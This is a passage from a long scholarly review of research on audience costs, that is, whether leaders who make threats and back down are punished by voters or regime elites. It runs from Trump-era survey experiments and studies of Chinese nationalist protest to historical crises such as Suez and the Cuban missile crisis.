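The president in these early scripts had no name, but real presidents have supporters who may forgive them a good deal. Trump said during the 2016 campaign that he could shoot somebody on Fifth Avenue without losing voters. In *Is There a Trump Effect?*, Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019) tested whether the same was true of empty threats. They ran an experiment during the transition after the 2016 election in which the leader who backed down was Donald Trump, Barack Obama or just "The President".

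Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally for backing down. The general pattern did not depend on who the leader was, and respondents did not seem to punish their own party's leader less. Both Trump and Obama could reduce the penalty by saying that backing down was "in America's interest", and Democrats accepted this justification from Trump even though they doubted his credibility.

Party loyalty mattered surprisingly little, possibly in part because Trump had not yet taken office. Respondents were judging an imaginary retreat by a man with no record of governing. Sarah Croco and Jared McDonald studied a real reversal. Trump had spent years tweeting his opposition to American air strikes in Syria, then ordered one in April 2017. They reported in the *Washington Post* the following month that his supporters did not care about the change.

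The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because Trump's reversal on Syria was a decision to use force after arguing against it, not an empty threat. But the contrast suggests that people may judge a familiar politician's real decision differently from one in a hypothetical scenario. Croco, Michael Hanmer and McDonald pursued this in *At What Cost?* (2021), which re-examines audience costs in more realistic settings than an unnamed president facing an unnamed invader. Voters in such settings already have opinions about the politician and the policy, and these can easily outweigh their preference for consistency.

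### Threats that voters want the president to break

The pattern is quite different for threats about trade, of which Trump made many. In January 2018 he threatened China over the alleged theft of intellectual property, and five days later he imposed tariffs on imported washing machines and solar panels. In September he put a 10 percent tariff on $200 billion of Chinese goods and threatened to raise it to 25 percent at the new year. He then postponed the increase until March, and in February 2019 he postponed it again without setting a date.

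For *Trade Rage* (2021), Casler and Clark ran survey experiments in January and April 2019, in the middle of this dispute. Respondents read about a US trade deficit with China, Canada or an unnamed country, under a president who was a Democrat, a Republican or of no stated party. The president either left tariffs alone, threatened to raise them and backed down, or threatened to raise them and did so.

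Casler and Clark found that Americans thought less of the president for threatening tariffs, and also for carrying out the threat. Respondents generally supported backing down. Casler and Clark concluded from the approval ratings and the reasons respondents gave in their own words that people were worried about paying higher prices. They expected that workers in industries competing with imports might like tariffs better, but found no evidence that they did.

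In Kertzer and Brutger's terms, a tariff threat had a belligerence cost but no inconsistency cost. If anything, the president would have lost more support by carrying out the threat. Chinese officials who knew this would have had no reason to think that American voters would punish him for backing down, although he might have carried out his threats for his own reasons, as he did several times.

These results come from a period when tariffs were constantly in the news and people could connect them with shop prices. When a policy's costs are less obvious, voters may focus more on whether the president does what he said. Casler and Clark note that other researchers have found ordinary audience costs for threats of economic sanctions, whose cost to the public at home is usually harder to see. If voters can feel the expense of keeping a commitment, audience costs therefore support it less than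 a survey about a distant invasion would suggest.

### From disapproval to political risk

The drop in approval that Tomz measured does not by itself show that backing down threatens a leader's career, partly because he compared backing down with staying out without making a threat. A president who has already made a threat must choose between backing down and fighting, and he may lose support either way. If backing down would leave his approval at 44 percent and an unpopular war would leave it at 35, his voters give him a reason to back down, even though they would have liked him better if he had kept quiet.

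Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, pointed out that Tomz had not measured how audience costs compare with the political cost of going to war. They ran two large experiments on representative samples and recorded presidential approval after every possible outcome of a crisis, including war. How the two costs compared depended partly on the president's party. This is compatible with Evers and colleagues' finding that Republicans and Democrats punish equally, because a president's party can affect what the public expects of him even if his opponents are no harsher than his supporters.

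Disapproval also has to change votes to affect an election. Suppose that one in eight of the people whom an empty threat turns against the president would change their vote because of it. Tomz's 16-point effect would then shift the votes of 2 percent of the electorate, which is enough to decide only a close election. The real fraction can't be estimated from the survey, because respondents react within minutes and are told nothing else the president has done. By election day, voters will have had months or years to forget the crisis, and most will be thinking about prices and jobs.

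Everyone in an experiment is told about the broken threat, but real voters may not hear of it. Potter and Baum (2014) argue in *Looking for Audience Costs in All the Wrong Places* that the public depends on opposition politicians to point out a broken threat and on mass media to report it. They conclude that democracies do not generate credibility automatically. The experimental figures are therefore probably closer to an upper limit on the electoral damage than to an average, at least for a broken threat that attracts little coverage.

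Politicians may still worry that voters will punish an empty threat. In the 2006 interviews, Tomz and his students gave 47 British members of parliament a version of the invasion story with a British prime minister. Of those who read about an empty threat, 59 percent expected most voters to disapprove, compared with 15 percent of those who read that the prime minister stayed out. The difference is 44 percentage points, but with so few politicians it could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 66.

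The politicians were predicting what a majority of Britons would think, while the American respondents were giving their own opinions. The 44 points and the 16 points therefore measure different things, and the gap between them does not show that the politicians overestimated their voters' anger by a factor of three. The survey of politicians does show that many of them expected an empty threat to be unpopular. A leader who expects this has a reason to keep his word even if his voters would have forgiven him.

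## 2008 to 2025: who can punish an autocrat

Unlike the Americans and Britons in these experiments, an autocrat's subjects usually can't vote him out, so any audience cost he faces has to come from something other than an election. Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, argued that the senior officials around him can often impose one. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argued that protesters can too, if the government lets them gather.

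### When colleagues can remove a dictator

Weeks pointed out that most autocrats need the support of party leaders, generals or relatives, and that rulers like Saddam Hussein or Kim Jong Il, who crushed their rivals and answered to nobody, are a minority. Scholars writing about audience costs had tended to treat such rulers as typical. Weeks set out three conditions for an autocrat's supporters to create audience costs, as voters do in a democracy. The supporters must be able and willing to act together against the leader, and they must think worse of him for dropping a threat than for never making one. Foreigners must also be able to see that he is vulnerable.

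Acting together is difficult because a plotter who moves alone can be severely punished. Suppose two ministers both want to replace their president. If both move against him, each gains 10. If only one does, that minister goes to prison, which he counts as a loss of 50. A minister should then join the plot only if he is more than 83 percent sure that the other will. If the penalty were only dismissal, a loss of 5, he would need to be just over 33 percent sure.

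Ministers who want to punish an autocrat can reassure each other by talking, provided nobody reports the conversation. Weeks therefore looked at who controls the secret police. Before Soviet leaders removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, they secured the support of the KGB, the secret police, as well as majorities in the party's Central Committee and Presidium. Khrushchev had no police force of his own to warn him. Stalin had controlled the secret police himself and could imprison or kill officials as he liked.

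Plotters also have to consider whether they would keep their own jobs. Haile Selassie, the emperor of Ethiopia, promoted trusted ministers from obscurity, and they stood to lose everything if he fell. Nearly all top Soviet officials kept their posts after Khrushchev's removal because their careers did not depend on him. A ruler could try to buy off his angry colleagues, but Weeks noted that doing so would itself be a penalty for retreating.

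Weeks had less evidence on whether elites dislike a leader who backs down. Others had argued that voters do because backing down damages the country's reputation or raises doubts about the leader's competence, and she saw no reason why a general or a party secretary should care less about either. Her experimental evidence was Tomz's survey of ordinary Americans. One important difference is that members of a politburo may know exactly why the leader retreated, which would make them harder to fool with a false excuse but more likely to accept a good one. Weeks wrote that the identity and interests of these elite audiences were poorly understood.

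For her last condition, visibility, foreigners need to know only that the elites could remove the leader if they wanted to, not what the elites think about the dispute. They can judge this from how earlier leaders left office and from whether the present one can purge his colleagues. Foreign newspapers reported how members of the Argentine junta ousted three leaders between 1976 and 1983. They also reported that Kim Il Sung had purged 17 of the 26 members of North Korea's Politburo and put relatives in powerful positions.

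Schultz's theory requires an opposition party that is legal, well informed and free to criticize the government in public, because otherwise a rival can't learn anything from the party's support. Weeks's theory requires only a few officials who know about the broken threat, and a ruler can hardly hide it from them even if he controls every newspaper.

### Which autocracies meet the conditions

Weeks sorted autocracies using an earlier version of Barbara Geddes's classification. In a single-party regime, officials rise through the party and expect to stay in politics if the leader goes. In a military regime, officers win promotion mainly by merit and seniority, and a junta or council usually handles the succession. Both groups can therefore punish a leader. Officials in a personalist regime usually can't, because they fear the leader and depend on him.

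In a dynastic monarchy, a term Weeks took from the political scientist Michael Herb, the royal family fills the important posts and can replace the king with another relative. In other monarchies, the ruler keeps his family out of high office and appoints loyal followers, much as a personalist dictator does. The Shah of Iran ruled this way.

In a regime less than about three years old, the leader may be very insecure, but foreigners don't yet know the real rules. Weeks applied this to new democracies as well as new autocracies. After a country's first free election, for example, other governments may doubt that voters will get a second one.

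### How often the target resisted

To test the argument, Weeks used the Militarized Interstate Disputes data set, a record of threats and uses of force between states since 1816. She checked whether the target in each dispute responded with military action. If audience costs make some challengers' threats more believable, targets should resist those challengers less often. This measure reduces the selection problem because it doesn't require any leader to have backed down and been punished for it.

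Her sample contained 1,582 disputes from 1946 to 1999. When she grouped all autocracies together, she found, as earlier researchers had, that targets resisted democracies less often. She then separated the autocracies by type and estimated how likely a target would be to resist each kind of challenger in an otherwise typical dispute over a government's policy.

| Challenger | Who could punish the leader | Estimated chance that the target resists |
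|---|---|---|
| Stable democracy | Voters | About 27% |
| Single-party regime | Senior party officials | About 27% |
| Dynastic monarchy | The royal family | About 27% |
| Mixed autocracy | Varies | About 27% |
| Military regime | Fellow officers | About 37% |
| New democracy | Voters, under untested rules | 44% |
| Personalist regime | Hardly anyone | 48% |

The advantage that earlier studies found for democracies seems to have come from comparing them with an average that included personalist dictators and unsettled regimes. Single-party states did about as well as democracies, although they ban opposition parties. Weeks pointed out that Schultz's theory can't explain this, because nobody in such a state can publicly endorse or oppose a threat in the way his model requires.

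The results held when she left out countries that appear in many disputes, including China, the Soviet Union and the United States, and when she accounted for the target's type of government. The degree of autocracy did not explain the differences either, and personalist regimes were not much more autocratic than the others on the standard scale.

The estimate for military regimes is less certain: it is ten points higher than the figure for democracies, but its range of uncertainty includes 27 percent. Weeks could not show that military regimes are less believable than democracies, but this does not establish that they are equally believable. The mixed group also fits her argument a little awkwardly. It contains stable autocracies that Geddes had not classified, such as South Africa under apartheid. In the raw figures, targets resisted these states least of all, yet nobody has identified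 a common audience that could punish all their leaders.

Targets might also resist personalist dictators for reasons unrelated to audience costs. A dictator who needs his army at home to prevent an uprising would take a risk by sending it abroad, and a rival might resist because it knows this. Weeks replied that such a dictator would also worry less about casualties, and that a foreign war might keep his officers busy. Both replies are reasonable, but the data on resistance can't show why targets resisted. Later researchers re-examined the disputes and found that many involved no clear threat, which is a problem for both Weeks's figures and the earlier ones that favoured democracies.

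Her criticism of the earlier work is better supported than her explanation of the new pattern. Autocracies differ enough that a single average for all of them is misleading, whatever causes the differences.

### Officers and civilians

In her 2014 book *Dictators at War and Peace*, Weeks asked what elites want. She kept the distinction between leaders whom elites can constrain and those they can't, and added one between civilian and military regimes, which gives four types. A constrained civilian leader heads a *machine*, such as the Soviet Union after Stalin. A constrained military leader heads a *junta*, such as Argentina's. An unconstrained civilian leader is a *boss*, such as Stalin, and an unconstrained military leader is a *strongman*, such as Idi Amin in Uganda.

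She argued that officers tend to see force as a normal and effective tool because of their training, while civilian officials are more aware of its costs. The evidence on who starts conflicts broadly supported her, since machines were no more belligerent than democracies and the other three types were more belligerent.

The book is mainly about starting wars, but it also bears on audience costs. Kertzer and Brutger found that hawks and doves punish a president for different things, and people inside a regime should differ in a similar way. A junta's officers may be furious with a general who makes a threat and drops it, while a machine's civilian officials might be relieved. If so, a machine's leader could be highly accountable and still have little to fear from backing down, but a reckless threat could get him into trouble before he had decided whether to carry it out. The distinction matters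 for China, which political scientists usually classed as a machine after Mao, though they disagree about how far Xi Jinping has changed that.

### What outsiders could see of Khrushchev

The risk that Soviet elites would punish Khrushchev was as visible abroad as Weeks's argument requires. Western governments knew that he could fall. His colleagues had tried to remove him in 1957, and the party announced it afterwards. Weeks found reports in the London *Times* in November 1962 that he was facing criticism at home for withdrawing Soviet missiles from Cuba, followed in the spring of 1963 by stories about whether he would keep his job.

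But foreigners had very little evidence about how much additional damage Khrushchev would suffer from backing down. He stayed in power for two years after the missile crisis. When his colleagues removed him, they also had complaints about harvests and his constant reorganizations of the party, so even with hindsight it is hard to say how much Cuba contributed. Khrushchev himself failed to see the plot coming. An American official in 1962 could have defended almost any estimate of how much a retreat would hurt Khrushchev.

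People plotting against a leader do so in secret, so foreign governments have trouble seeing them too. A democracy's rival can look up the date of the next election and read the polls, while a single-party state's rival may have to rely on earlier successions and on who stood next to whom at a parade. Weeks's categories probably identify the right regimes on average, but they give a foreign government only a rough idea of the punishment a particular leader would face for a particular retreat.

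### Letting crowds into the street

Weiss argues that an autocratic government sends a signal foreigners can see for themselves when it permits an anti-foreign protest, because doing so is risky. A march against Japan or the United States can turn into a march against the ruling party, and sending police to break up a patriotic crowd makes the government look as if it is siding with foreigners.

Suppose a government would lose 4 by conceding quietly and 10 by standing firm, so it would concede. Now suppose it first allows large protests, and conceding in front of the crowds would carry a one-in-ten chance of an uprising in which it would lose another 100. It would now lose 14 on average by conceding, so it stands firm. The protests have tied its hands. Protests also carry some risk even if the government never concedes, much like a sunk cost, so a government that cares little about the dispute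 would do better to prevent them.

Weiss extended the argument in *Powerful Patriots* (2014), which covers China's handling of nationalist protests from 1978 to 2012, to show that stopping a protest can also be a signal. A government that holds back its nationalists gives up some popularity at home for the sake of a settlement, which is a reason to believe it wants one. The argument therefore applies to what Schelling called promises and assurances, as well as to threats.

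Weiss compared two crises between China and the United States. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The US government said it had used an outdated map, which few people in China believed. For several days, crowds threw stones at the American embassy in Beijing while the ambassador, James Sasser, was stuck inside. The Chinese authorities provided buses to take students there. In Chengdu, protesters set fire to the American consul's residence. Hu Jintao, then China's vice president, went on television to support lawful protest and warn against going too far. President Bill Clinton apologized publicly, and the United States later agreed to pay compensation for the victims and the building.

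On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died, and the American aircraft made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. China held the 24 crew members for eleven days and demanded an apology. This time the authorities prevented street protests. The crew went home after the American ambassador delivered a letter. It said the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing without permission, but it did not accept blame for the collision.

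According to Weiss, American officials saw the crowds of 1999 as a sign that public anger constrained China's leaders, and the absence of crowds in 2001 as a sign that Beijing wanted to protect its relationship with Washington.

The two incidents differ in other ways that could account for the outcomes. In 1999 the United States had bombed an embassy and admitted that it was a mistake, so it would probably have apologized even without protests in Beijing. In 2001 each side blamed the other for the collision, and China was holding 24 Americans, which put more pressure on the United States than any protest. The comparison is better evidence of what American officials believed than that protests won concessions.

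The buses also complicate Weiss's argument, which depends on the anger being real enough that officials could lose control of it. If a government can bring students to an embassy and take them home when it likes, protests are not very risky and reveal little. The anger seems to have been real in 1999, and the buses may have been partly a way to keep students together and supervised, but a foreign observer would have had trouble telling how much of the crowd's behaviour the authorities could control.

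Krosin and Shaver (2024), in *Media Freedom, Nationalist Protests, and Audience Costs*, use a model to ask why an autocrat would tolerate dissent in the media during a crisis. In the model, the autocrat uses her control of the media to persuade citizens to join anti-foreign protests, and larger protests are more likely to turn against her. One possible reason to tolerate dissent is that citizens have little reason to believe a press that only repeats the official line, and may not protest when it tries to stir up anger.

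Later evidence suggests that foreign specialists do take Chinese public anger seriously. For *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, Chubb (2024) surveyed 799 experts, including analysts, former officials and policy advisers, in countries such as Japan, Vietnam, India and Australia. They judged a hypothetical crisis with China before and after Beijing issued a public threat, led a wave of online outrage and permitted street demonstrations. Afterwards, they thought China more likely to use force, impose economic punishment and refuse to back down.

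However, the public anger generally moved the experts towards policies that Beijing would not want. A signal can convince a rival that China is serious and still make the rival less willing to give way. The before-and-after comparison also measures the combined effect of the official threat and the public anger, so the anger may explain only part of the change.

In *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling* (2026), Chubb argues that protest can work as a signal even when the leader is not politically vulnerable. Vivid public anger draws foreigners' attention to a threat they might otherwise overlook. If they also see the state managing that anger, they have some reason to believe it will calm the public if they comply. This would supply the assurance left unspoken in Schelling's "stop or I'll shoot", that the speaker won't shoot if the other side stops.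 The buses, as a visible sign of official control, would then make this assurance more believable instead of less.

### Do Chinese citizens punish a broken threat?

Weiss's argument depends on ordinary Chinese people minding if their government backed down. Li and Chen (2021) tested this in *Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime* by repeating Tomz's invasion experiment in China. They surveyed 3,261 Chinese adults online in February and October 2014, according to their 2018 preprint.

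Disapproval was 12 percentage points higher when the Chinese government made an empty threat than when it stayed out. Tomz found a 16-point difference in the United States. The Chinese difference was 5.6 points in the February round, which could have been due to chance, and 14 points in the October round, when the sample was about twice as large.

Escalating before backing down affected the penalty differently in China and the United States. In Tomz's survey, the penalty rose to 23 points if the president had used force and to 32 if American troops had died. In China, it fell to about 7 points if the government had displayed or used its forces without losses, and returned to 13 if Chinese troops had died. Li and Chen suggest that respondents gave the government some credit for showing strength. The drop does not fit Fearon's waiting contest, in which backing down becomes steadily more damaging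 as a crisis continues. If the result holds in real crises, a Chinese government could send ships towards a disputed island and then recall them with less political damage than if it had backed down after only a verbal threat.

Li and Chen worried that the scenario was a poor fit for China, which officially opposes intervening in other countries. In May 2015 they gave another 2,114 people a more realistic story about a United Nations peacekeeping mission. Compared with a government that never offered to take part, one that promised troops but sent none faced 7.3 points more disapproval, and one that withdrew its troops halfway through faced 10 points more.

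Unlike Tomz's experiment, this one included respondents who read that China promised troops and kept its promise. They disapproved almost exactly as much as those who read that China stayed out. In Kertzer and Brutger's terms, the promise had no belligerence cost, and nearly all of the 7 to 10 points came from breaking it. The effect is smaller than Tomz's headline figure, but it is better evidence of a penalty that would hold a government to its word. It also concerns a promise of help rather than a threat, though a government breaks this kind of promise by doing too little.

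Li and Chen asked people who disapproved of the broken promise to explain why. Of 256 usable answers, 62 percent mentioned China's international reputation or credibility. Another 19 percent thought the mission's failure would hurt Chinese interests, and 13 percent thought taking part was the right thing to do. These answers support the reputation explanation, which Nomikos and Sambanis had found weak among Americans. But people's stated reasons may not be their real ones, and it is easy to write in a survey that one's country should keep its word.

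Li and Chen asked all respondents whether countries need to honour their commitments, and 78 percent said yes. The question is somewhat leading. A few respondents disagreed, including one who wrote, "The United States is still powerful even after breaking its commitment."

The penalty for backing down was 11 points among people outside the Communist Party and only 6.3 among party members. This is weak evidence against Weeks. The survey had fewer than 200 party members in the group that read about China staying out, so a gap of under 5 points could easily be chance. Party members also differ from the elites Weeks describes, because ordinary members don't choose the leader. Li and Chen cite an estimate that fewer than 500 people do, including the Central Committee and top military commanders, and nobody can run a survey experiment on them.

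*Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) cites Smetana's (2025) experiments in Russia, together with the Chinese studies, as evidence that audience costs exist in dictatorships. Scholars usually class Vladimir Putin's government as personalist. Russians may disapprove of a broken threat as much as anyone, but by Weeks's reasoning, officials in a personalist regime are the least able to punish the leader for it.

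### Tough talk and ready excuses

How much public disapproval a Chinese leader risks also depends on how he words a threat. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe 2019) reports two survey experiments in China about territorial and maritime disputes, one hypothetical and the other reminding respondents of selected recent events. Citizens disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened to use force. But they approved of vague threats that the government did not carry out, which Weiss and Dafoe call bluster.

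A government that becomes more popular by blustering has a reason to bluster whether or not it intends to act, so a foreign rival should learn almost nothing from a statement that China "will not stand idly by". The rival can learn more from a statement that Chinese forces will fire on any ship crossing a particular line, because citizens can tell whether the government kept its word. Schelling made the same point about a promise to increase exports "as much as possible".

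Weiss and Dafoe also found that the government could raise approval by presenting restraint now as the way to success later. References to China's past mistreatment by foreign powers raised approval too.

In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2017) used a 2015 experiment in China to test four ways the government could justify not using force in a hypothetical conflict with Japan. It could pledge economic sanctions instead, appeal to China's identity as a peaceful country, accept United Nations mediation, or point out what a war would do to China's development. The results suggest that all four could make backing down more acceptable to the public, although many analysts had argued that nationalism leaves Chinese leaders little room to compromise. American military threats, however, could make the public more hostile and a retreat harder.

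These strategies weaken a Chinese threat in the same way that "new information" weakens an American president's. Quek and Johnston note evidence that Chinese leaders may prefer this flexibility, which is consistent with Reiter's argument that governments avoid tying their hands. The finding about American threats suggests that a rival can affect China's audience costs, and that public pressure from Washington may increase them just when Washington most wants China to back down.

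Opinion can also change without any official speech. Yue (2021), in *Harnessing the Masses*, ran further experiments on Chinese opinion during international conflicts and found that support for hawkish policies can fade and that the state has only limited influence over what people think. A government would therefore benefit from waiting before it retreats, but would have more trouble if it needed people to accept its explanation quickly.

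### Candour and censorship

Respondents in all the Chinese surveys may have been afraid to criticize their government. Those in Li and Chen's first two rounds were not especially reluctant, since 41 percent disapproved of what the government had done and 33 percent approved. The firms that polled 5,445 Chinese internet users for Weiss and Dafoe guaranteed anonymity, although some respondents may not have trusted the guarantee.

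Fear would probably make the measured audience cost too small. Suppose that 30 percent of people disapprove when the government stays out and 50 percent when it backs down, but that a third of those who disapprove hide it. Measured disapproval would then be 20 and 33 percent, a gap of 13 points instead of 20. Fear could also make the measured cost too large, because some people may think a show of patriotic anger is the safe answer and condemn a retreat more loudly in a survey than among friends.

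Another problem is that Li and Chen drew their sample from volunteers registered with an online survey firm, who tend to be younger, more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. In their data, the penalty was 10 points among college graduates and under 4 among the rest. The sample may therefore exaggerate how much the whole population cares, although urban graduates may be the people whose anger worries the government most.

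Even honest disapproval matters only if people act on it. Li and Chen asked 2,063 respondents what they would do if they were dissatisfied with China's foreign policy. Forty percent would do nothing, and another 15 percent had no complaints. Seventeen percent would complain on social media, 14 percent would talk to friends, 11 percent would contact the government or a representative, and only 2 percent mentioned protest.

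Two percent of China's population is still an enormous number of people, and a protest that begins with a few people can grow. But Li and Chen cite research by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, who found that China's censors tolerate much online criticism and concentrate on posts that could lead people to act together. The government therefore allows disapproval that does it little harm while suppressing the kind that could turn into punishment.

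Censorship can also keep citizens from learning that their government has retreated, which leaves them no reason to punish it. Every participant in a survey experiment reads that the government backed down, but Chinese newspapers would not report it that way. In 2001 the state media presented the American letter as the apology Beijing had demanded, while officials in Washington insisted it was not an apology. Many Chinese readers saw only the state media's version.

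Censorship does little to protect a leader from party elites, who know what was in the letter, but it protects him much better from the public, and foreign governments know this. A threat that appears only in the Chinese press should therefore carry less weight abroad than the survey results suggest. It should carry more if the government has already allowed street protests, because people who have marched for a week are harder to distract than people who have read an article.

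China's behaviour is consistent with a government that can usually back down without serious punishment at home. Tønnesson (2023), in *When and How China De-escalates in Crises*, studied three decades of crises in the South China Sea and elsewhere. He argues that China tends to retreat, amid heavy rhetoric, when it risks a major conflict, and to advance where it expects no serious resistance. The rhetoric fits Weiss and Dafoe's finding that bluster is popular even when no action follows. The selection effect applies here too, since Beijing may have retreated only in crises where doing so would do it little harm. But a rival that has watched China combine loud warnings with quiet retreats for thirty years has good reason to ignore the rhetoric and look for explicit threats or crowds in the streets.

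## 2011 to 2026: whether leaders and their rivals notice audience costs

Americans and Chinese both tell pollsters that they dislike it when a leader fails to carry out a threat. Their disapproval can affect a crisis only if the leader making the threat worries about it and the rival knows that the leader does. Two studies, in 2011 and 2012, looked for evidence of this in past crises and found very little.

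Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, reviewed crises since 1945 in which a democracy had threatened an autocracy. They closely studied the ones that should have fit the theory best, for example because the leader had issued a clear ultimatum or because officials had privately worried that voters would punish them. The best evidence would have been a public that opposed fighting before its leader threatened it, then punished the leader for not following through, but they found no clear case of this.

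One reason is that leaders seldom make threats precise enough for anyone to show that they broke them. Snyder and Borghard cite an older survey of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found no leader using a threat to take on a new commitment. Warnings of unspecified "grave consequences" were much more common. Vague wording gives a leader time to see how the rival reacts, and ways to back down. He can say that the rival's action was not the kind he had warned about, or that a minor measure, such as boycotting the rival's Olympics, has fulfilled the threat.

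The historian Marc Trachtenberg went further back in *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012), examining about a dozen great-power crises that ended without war and in which at least one side was a democracy. The course notes *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)* list his cases, from a European war scare in 1875 to the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. Trachtenberg asked whether democratic leaders had tried to tie their hands, and whether their adversaries had understood that backing down would hurt those leaders at home.

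In 1898, for example, Britain and France came close to war over Fashoda, a fort on the upper Nile. The British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published the diplomatic correspondence, and the speeches that followed were so fierce that he could no longer make even minor concessions. Trachtenberg thinks Salisbury had hoped the facts would calm people down, rather than meaning to tie his own hands. Snyder and Borghard add that the British public was furious as soon as it learned what the French were doing. If so, the publication was more a result of public anger than a cause of it.

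Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, read the same evidence differently, arguing that Salisbury ended up unable to compromise, whatever he had intended. Slantchev also pointed to Trachtenberg's account of the 1911 crisis over Morocco. The German foreign secretary, Kiderlen, deliberately aroused nationalist feeling, and his government then suffered heavy political damage for accepting what Germans saw as a humiliating defeat. That is very close to the audience cost Fearon described, and Germany was not a democracy.

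### Suez, Tehran and the Himalayas

Snyder and Borghard considered Suez their clearest case. On 30 October 1956, Britain and France gave Egypt twelve hours to pull its troops back from the canal and let British and French troops in, or they would intervene in "whatever strength may be necessary". Egypt refused. The British and French bombed its airfields and landed a small force at the northern end of the canal, then stopped within days when the United States threatened to cut off Britain's access to dollars.

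British voters mostly forgave the retreat. In September, 49 percent opposed sending an ultimatum and 34 percent supported it. After the ceasefire, 53 percent approved of how the prime minister, Anthony Eden, had handled the crisis. Eden resigned in January 1957 because of his health, though some hawkish Conservatives may have encouraged him to go. His party increased its majority at the next election. Labour attacked him for using force and for lying to Parliament, rather than for failing to finish what he had threatened.

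Suez seems a weaker test than Snyder and Borghard suggest, because Eden did attack. They reply that nobody in Britain claimed the half-hearted operation had fulfilled the ultimatum, but a voter who wanted Eden to keep his word could reasonably have thought he tried. The polls are better evidence for their broader claim that people judge a leader by whether they like the policy. Most Britons had not wanted a war and were glad when it stopped.

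Snyder and Borghard's evidence on the Iran hostage crisis is thinner. Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979. By January 1980, 58 percent of Americans thought President Jimmy Carter should have taken stronger action, but he didn't say publicly until April that military action might be the only step left. A rescue mission failed a week later, Carter took no further military action, and he lost the election that November. They found no direct complaints that he had failed to carry out a threat. But they acknowledge that no pollster asked about this, so the lack of complaints proves little.

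The closest case they found to a leader trapped by his own words was that of Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister. In 1959 he published his government's uncompromising letters to China about the two countries' disputed mountain border. He reportedly told a colleague that if he gave up territory he would no longer be prime minister. India moved troops forward, and China attacked and defeated them in 1962. However, Nehru had wanted a hard line from the start, and Indians opposed concessions because they saw China as an aggressor that India could beat. Neither his position nor theirs depended on his having made a threat.

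Nehru would have suffered for giving way, but an audience cost is only the extra punishment a leader faces for giving way after making a threat. If the public would punish a concession equally with or without a threat, the threat gives the leader no extra reason to fight. The same is true when voters judge a president by the outcome.

Firm public promises to an ally may not bind a leader much either. In *Audience Costs and the Vietnam War* (McAllister, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2014), Trachtenberg argues that John F. Kennedy never felt bound to do whatever it took to prevent South Vietnam's defeat, despite his strong public rhetoric. Bronwyn Lewis makes a similar case about Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger, who she thinks wanted only a "decent interval" between America's departure and South Vietnam's collapse. Richard Betts, one of the commentators, is half convinced. He points out that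 a president could plan to withdraw without victory while still hoping to avoid defeat.

### The Cuban missile crisis

On 22 October 1962, Kennedy announced on television that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. He demanded their removal and ordered a naval blockade. Six days later, Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. Fearon used the speech to illustrate his theory. On the surface it fits, because a democratic leader made a public demand that he could not easily drop and an autocrat gave way.

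If audience costs explain the outcome, Kennedy's speech must have made it more damaging for him to tolerate the missiles. Khrushchev or his advisers must also have considered how Congress and the voters would treat a president who made such a demand and then dropped it, and this must have made them more inclined to concede.

The evidence about Kennedy partly supports the theory. On 4 September he had warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if offensive missiles appeared in Cuba. On 16 October, in a secretly recorded meeting with his advisers about the missiles, he half-joked that he should have said he didn't care. He thought doing nothing was now riskier because the United States had ruled the missiles out. Two days later his treasury secretary, Douglas Dillon, passed a colleague a note suggesting that inaction could give the Republicans a majority in the House of Representatives. The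 day after his 22 October speech, Kennedy and his brother Robert agreed that the president would have been impeached if he had not acted.

But most of this pressure existed before Kennedy threatened anything. Seventy percent of Americans already wanted tougher measures against Cuba. He issued the September warning after a Republican senator, Kenneth Keating, publicized rumours of Soviet missiles. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later said the administration had issued the warning to satisfy opinion at home and had not seriously expected the Soviets to send nuclear weapons. Kennedy's "risks" may also have been foreign, since he worried a good deal about looking weak to Moscow and his allies.

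Kennedy's advisers did not regard the warning as binding either. The defense secretary, Robert McNamara, noted that Kennedy had promised action without specifying what kind, so a blockade and close surveillance might be enough. In the eventual bargain, Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and secretly to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Snyder and Borghard think he hid the Turkish concession mainly from his allies, but the secrecy also kept it from voters. Leaders can therefore make private concessions even after committing themselves publicly.

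The Soviet evidence supports the theory less well. Snyder and Borghard draw on historians' accounts to show that Khrushchev often talked about American politics but reasoned about it badly. He expected Kennedy to keep quiet about any missiles until after the November congressional elections, by which time they would be ready to fire. He thought Kennedy was controlled by the reactionaries around him but also lacked the resolve to stop the deployment. He consulted no experts on the United States. At their 1961 summit in Vienna, Kennedy had told him not to demand concessions that would weaken him at home. Khrushchev replied that an American withdrawal from Berlin would not affect American prestige and that "everybody will understand this."

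Khrushchev was no more attentive to Kennedy's audience costs near the end of the Cuban missile crisis, when Moscow publicly demanded the removal of the missiles in Turkey. Making the demand public made the trade much harder for Kennedy to accept. According to Khrushchev's foreign policy assistant, Oleg Troyanovsky, it never occurred to anyone that publicity would make things difficult for the White House.

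One piece of evidence on the other side is the Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko's warning to Khrushchev that putting missiles in Cuba would "cause a political explosion in the U.S." Trachtenberg accepted that the more sophisticated Soviet officials understood the domestic pressures on an American president, but he concluded that their superiors had ignored what they knew. Slantchev objected that Trachtenberg dismissed Gromyko too quickly. However, Gromyko gave his warning well before 4 September, at a time when Kennedy had not yet made a threat that he could break. He predicted that Americans would be angry about the missiles, which is what one would expect from Snyder and Borghard's explanation.

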